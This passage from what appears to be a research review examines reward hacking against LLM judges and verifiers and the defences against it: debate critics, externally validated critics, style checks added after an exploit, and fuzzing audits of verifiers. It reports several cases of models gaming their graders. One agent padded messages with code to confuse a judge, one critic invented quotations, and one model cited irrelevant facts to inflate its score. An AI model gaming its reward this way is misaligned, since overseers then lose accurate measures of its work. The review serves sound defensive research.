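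A weak judge makes this worse. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning and limited it to 50 words, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered most of the lost accuracy, but brought no benefit with the normal judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also found, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that debate helped only when the judge was capable enough.

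Debate slows training. Only about half of each batch trains the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Alternatives that use less compute did not work in their tests. Using critics that did not train alongside the solver was no better than using no critic, and asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking.

The critic would argue that a generated problem is unsound or that its reference answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues' solver prompt stated that every question was solvable, an assumption that would have to be dropped. Their critics often complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real, and these complaints rarely won a majority of votes. If a setter wrote the problems, some of these complaints would be right. The question about splitting six students into two teams has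 two readings, and the judge would have to distinguish it from questions open only to pedantic objections. If the critic won too often, VHG's gate would give sound problems a reward of zero.

### Critics whose claims can be checked

A critic gains less from being persuasive if something other than the judge checks its claims. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic reads an output and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external validator checks the claim. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the model that wrote the output earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

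Having the validator check only the claims most likely to be wrong also reduces the number of checks. Training this way raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training with a check on every fact reached 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many calls to the validator.

A critic is harder to exploit if it keeps learning. On programming problems, the share of a fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic in training stayed above 39%. When writing biographies, Qwen3-4B averaged 19.6 correct facts per biography before training, 21.6 after training against a learning critic, and 17.8 after training against a fixed one. Training against the fixed critic led to a slightly higher percentage of correct facts, 82.5% compared with 81.7%, because the model wrote less.

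A setter could respond in the same way, by writing simple problems that give a critic little to criticize. VHG's reward for difficulty would discourage this, at least as long as some hard problems passed.

The whole method depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts ended slightly below where it had started. For mathematics problems, a program could check some kinds of claim but not others:

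| Suspected flaw | What the critic would supply | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step in the solution | The claim that 10! contains 2⁸, not 2⁷ | A program that factorises 10! |
| Contradictory conditions | Legs of 6 and 8 and a hypotenuse of 12 | A calculator, using Pythagoras' theorem |
| More than one answer | Two values, 3 and −3, whose square is 9 | A program that substitutes both |
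| Missing value of n | Two values of n that give different answers: one square divisor for 3!, thirty for 10! | A program that counts them |
| Ambiguous wording | Two readings, giving 10 and 20 ways to form teams | A person or an LLM judge |

For the first four flaws, this would replace a broad judgment about the whole pair with a small exact check. A model would still have to translate the problem's wording into something a program can run, and it could get that wrong. The critic could also miss a flaw, so a pair with no confirmed objections could still be unsound.

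### Adding a check after an exploit

Developers can also wait for an exploit to appear and then block it. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe doing this with a verifier for AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. The verifier uses a program to check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and an LLM judge to check flexible ones, such as the wording of a message.

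When the researchers used this verifier as a reward, an agent learned to fill its messages with complicated code instead of an answer, which confused the judge into accepting them. The researchers report that adding a general check on message style stopped the exploit and that no further reward hacking followed.

This is a better outcome than in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where the solver replaced every blocked pattern with another. This may be because the style check covered a broad class of strange messages, not just one pattern. Exact checks on the agent's other actions may also have left it fewer alternatives. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the combined verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for an LLM judge given all the criteria in one prompt. But Froger and colleagues give few details of the follow-up runs, so it is unclear how hard the agent had to search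 for another exploit.

VHG's rule filter already works in a similar way, and adding a style check would take little extra work. The check could reject solutions that address the judge, praise themselves or contain text unrelated to the mathematics. It would not catch a clearly written problem with a missing condition. Someone also has to notice the exploit first, which is much easier when an output is full of strange code than when it looks like a normal problem.

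### Testing the verifier before training

Researchers can look for a verifier's mistakes before a model learns to exploit them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Ray alters answers in known ways, runs them through a lenient verifier and a stricter one, and examines the answers that only the lenient verifier accepts.

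One deliberately flawed mathematics checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong outputs, mainly because it took the first number it found as the answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and reading numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. Ray also tested the existing open-source checker math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of the same type. A stricter checker accepted none, but it could read only 76% of all outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify. Stricter checking can therefore exclude valid ways of writing an answer.

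These tests used programs as verifiers, not LLM judges, and Ray did not train a language model against them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did train small models to write programs, with about three tests per problem. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed those tests but failed a larger set of about 105. This count predicted fairly well which problems would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

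Using the larger set of tests as the reward removed an 8.4-point inflation in the measured reward, but the trained model's accuracy on new problems was only 0.2 points higher, which could easily be chance. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during the 400 steps, so the models evidently did not learn to exploit the weak tests. Zhang also found that only about half of the supposedly wrong programs were clearly wrong, because the larger set of tests also had faults. The audit was good at finding where errors would earn a reward, but it did not show how much harm those errors would do.

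In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what kind of failure each flawed verifier would cause. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. A program could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision. Before training, they measured how often each flawed verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

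One verifier checked only that the cited facts were enough to determine the decision and did not penalise irrelevant ones. It preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time and tended to score explanations too highly. During training, the model learned to cite extra facts, in one case eight when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87.

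Another verifier checked only whether the model had named the right decision. It was no better than chance at choosing between explanations, but it failed differently from the first, giving nearly every response full marks. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. In further runs with other models and settings, training with the first verifier always produced a worse model than training with the exact score, though the gap varied widely. Using an LLM judge did no harm in these experiments, but it was used only to identify which facts an explanation cited.

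The first verifier's flaw resembles the gap in VHG's five verdicts that could let the triangle problem pass despite its redundant condition. A setter might learn to add redundant conditions more often, much as this model learned to cite extra facts.

A similar audit could test a judge of generated problems. Researchers would take pairs they know are sound and introduce one flaw into each. In the pair about square divisors of 10!, for example, they could replace 10! with n!, change 2⁸ to 2⁷ and carry the mistake through to an answer of 24, or add a second question that the solution doesn't answer. They would then record the judge's false-positive rate for each type of flaw and how often it rejects the original pairs. If the judge accepted none of 100 pairs with a given flaw, its true false-positive rate for that flaw would probably be below 3%. In VHG, with a judge that accepts 90% of sound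 pairs, problems with that flaw would then earn a higher average reward than sound problems only if the solver got the sound ones right about 97% of the time or more.

This would take a few hundred calls to the judge, very little compute compared with a training run. But artificial flaws may be easier to spot than those a setter produces. Froger and colleagues warn that such tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, so they also labelled real runs by hand. Researchers would have to label samples of a setter's output in the same way, and repeat this as training changes the flaws it produces.

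Some of that checking could be automatic. Huang, Zeng and colleagues noticed their solver's exploit because GPT-4o regraded 1,000 responses at each checkpoint, but a regrading model can be fooled too, as the invented policies fooled GPT-4.1. If a setter's training included some integration problems, a program could check those exactly. Having the LLM judge grade the same pairs would then reveal any rise in its false-positive rate during training. But a setter could learn to confine its exploits to subjects without an exact check, so a low false-positive rate on integrals would not rule out errors elsewhere.
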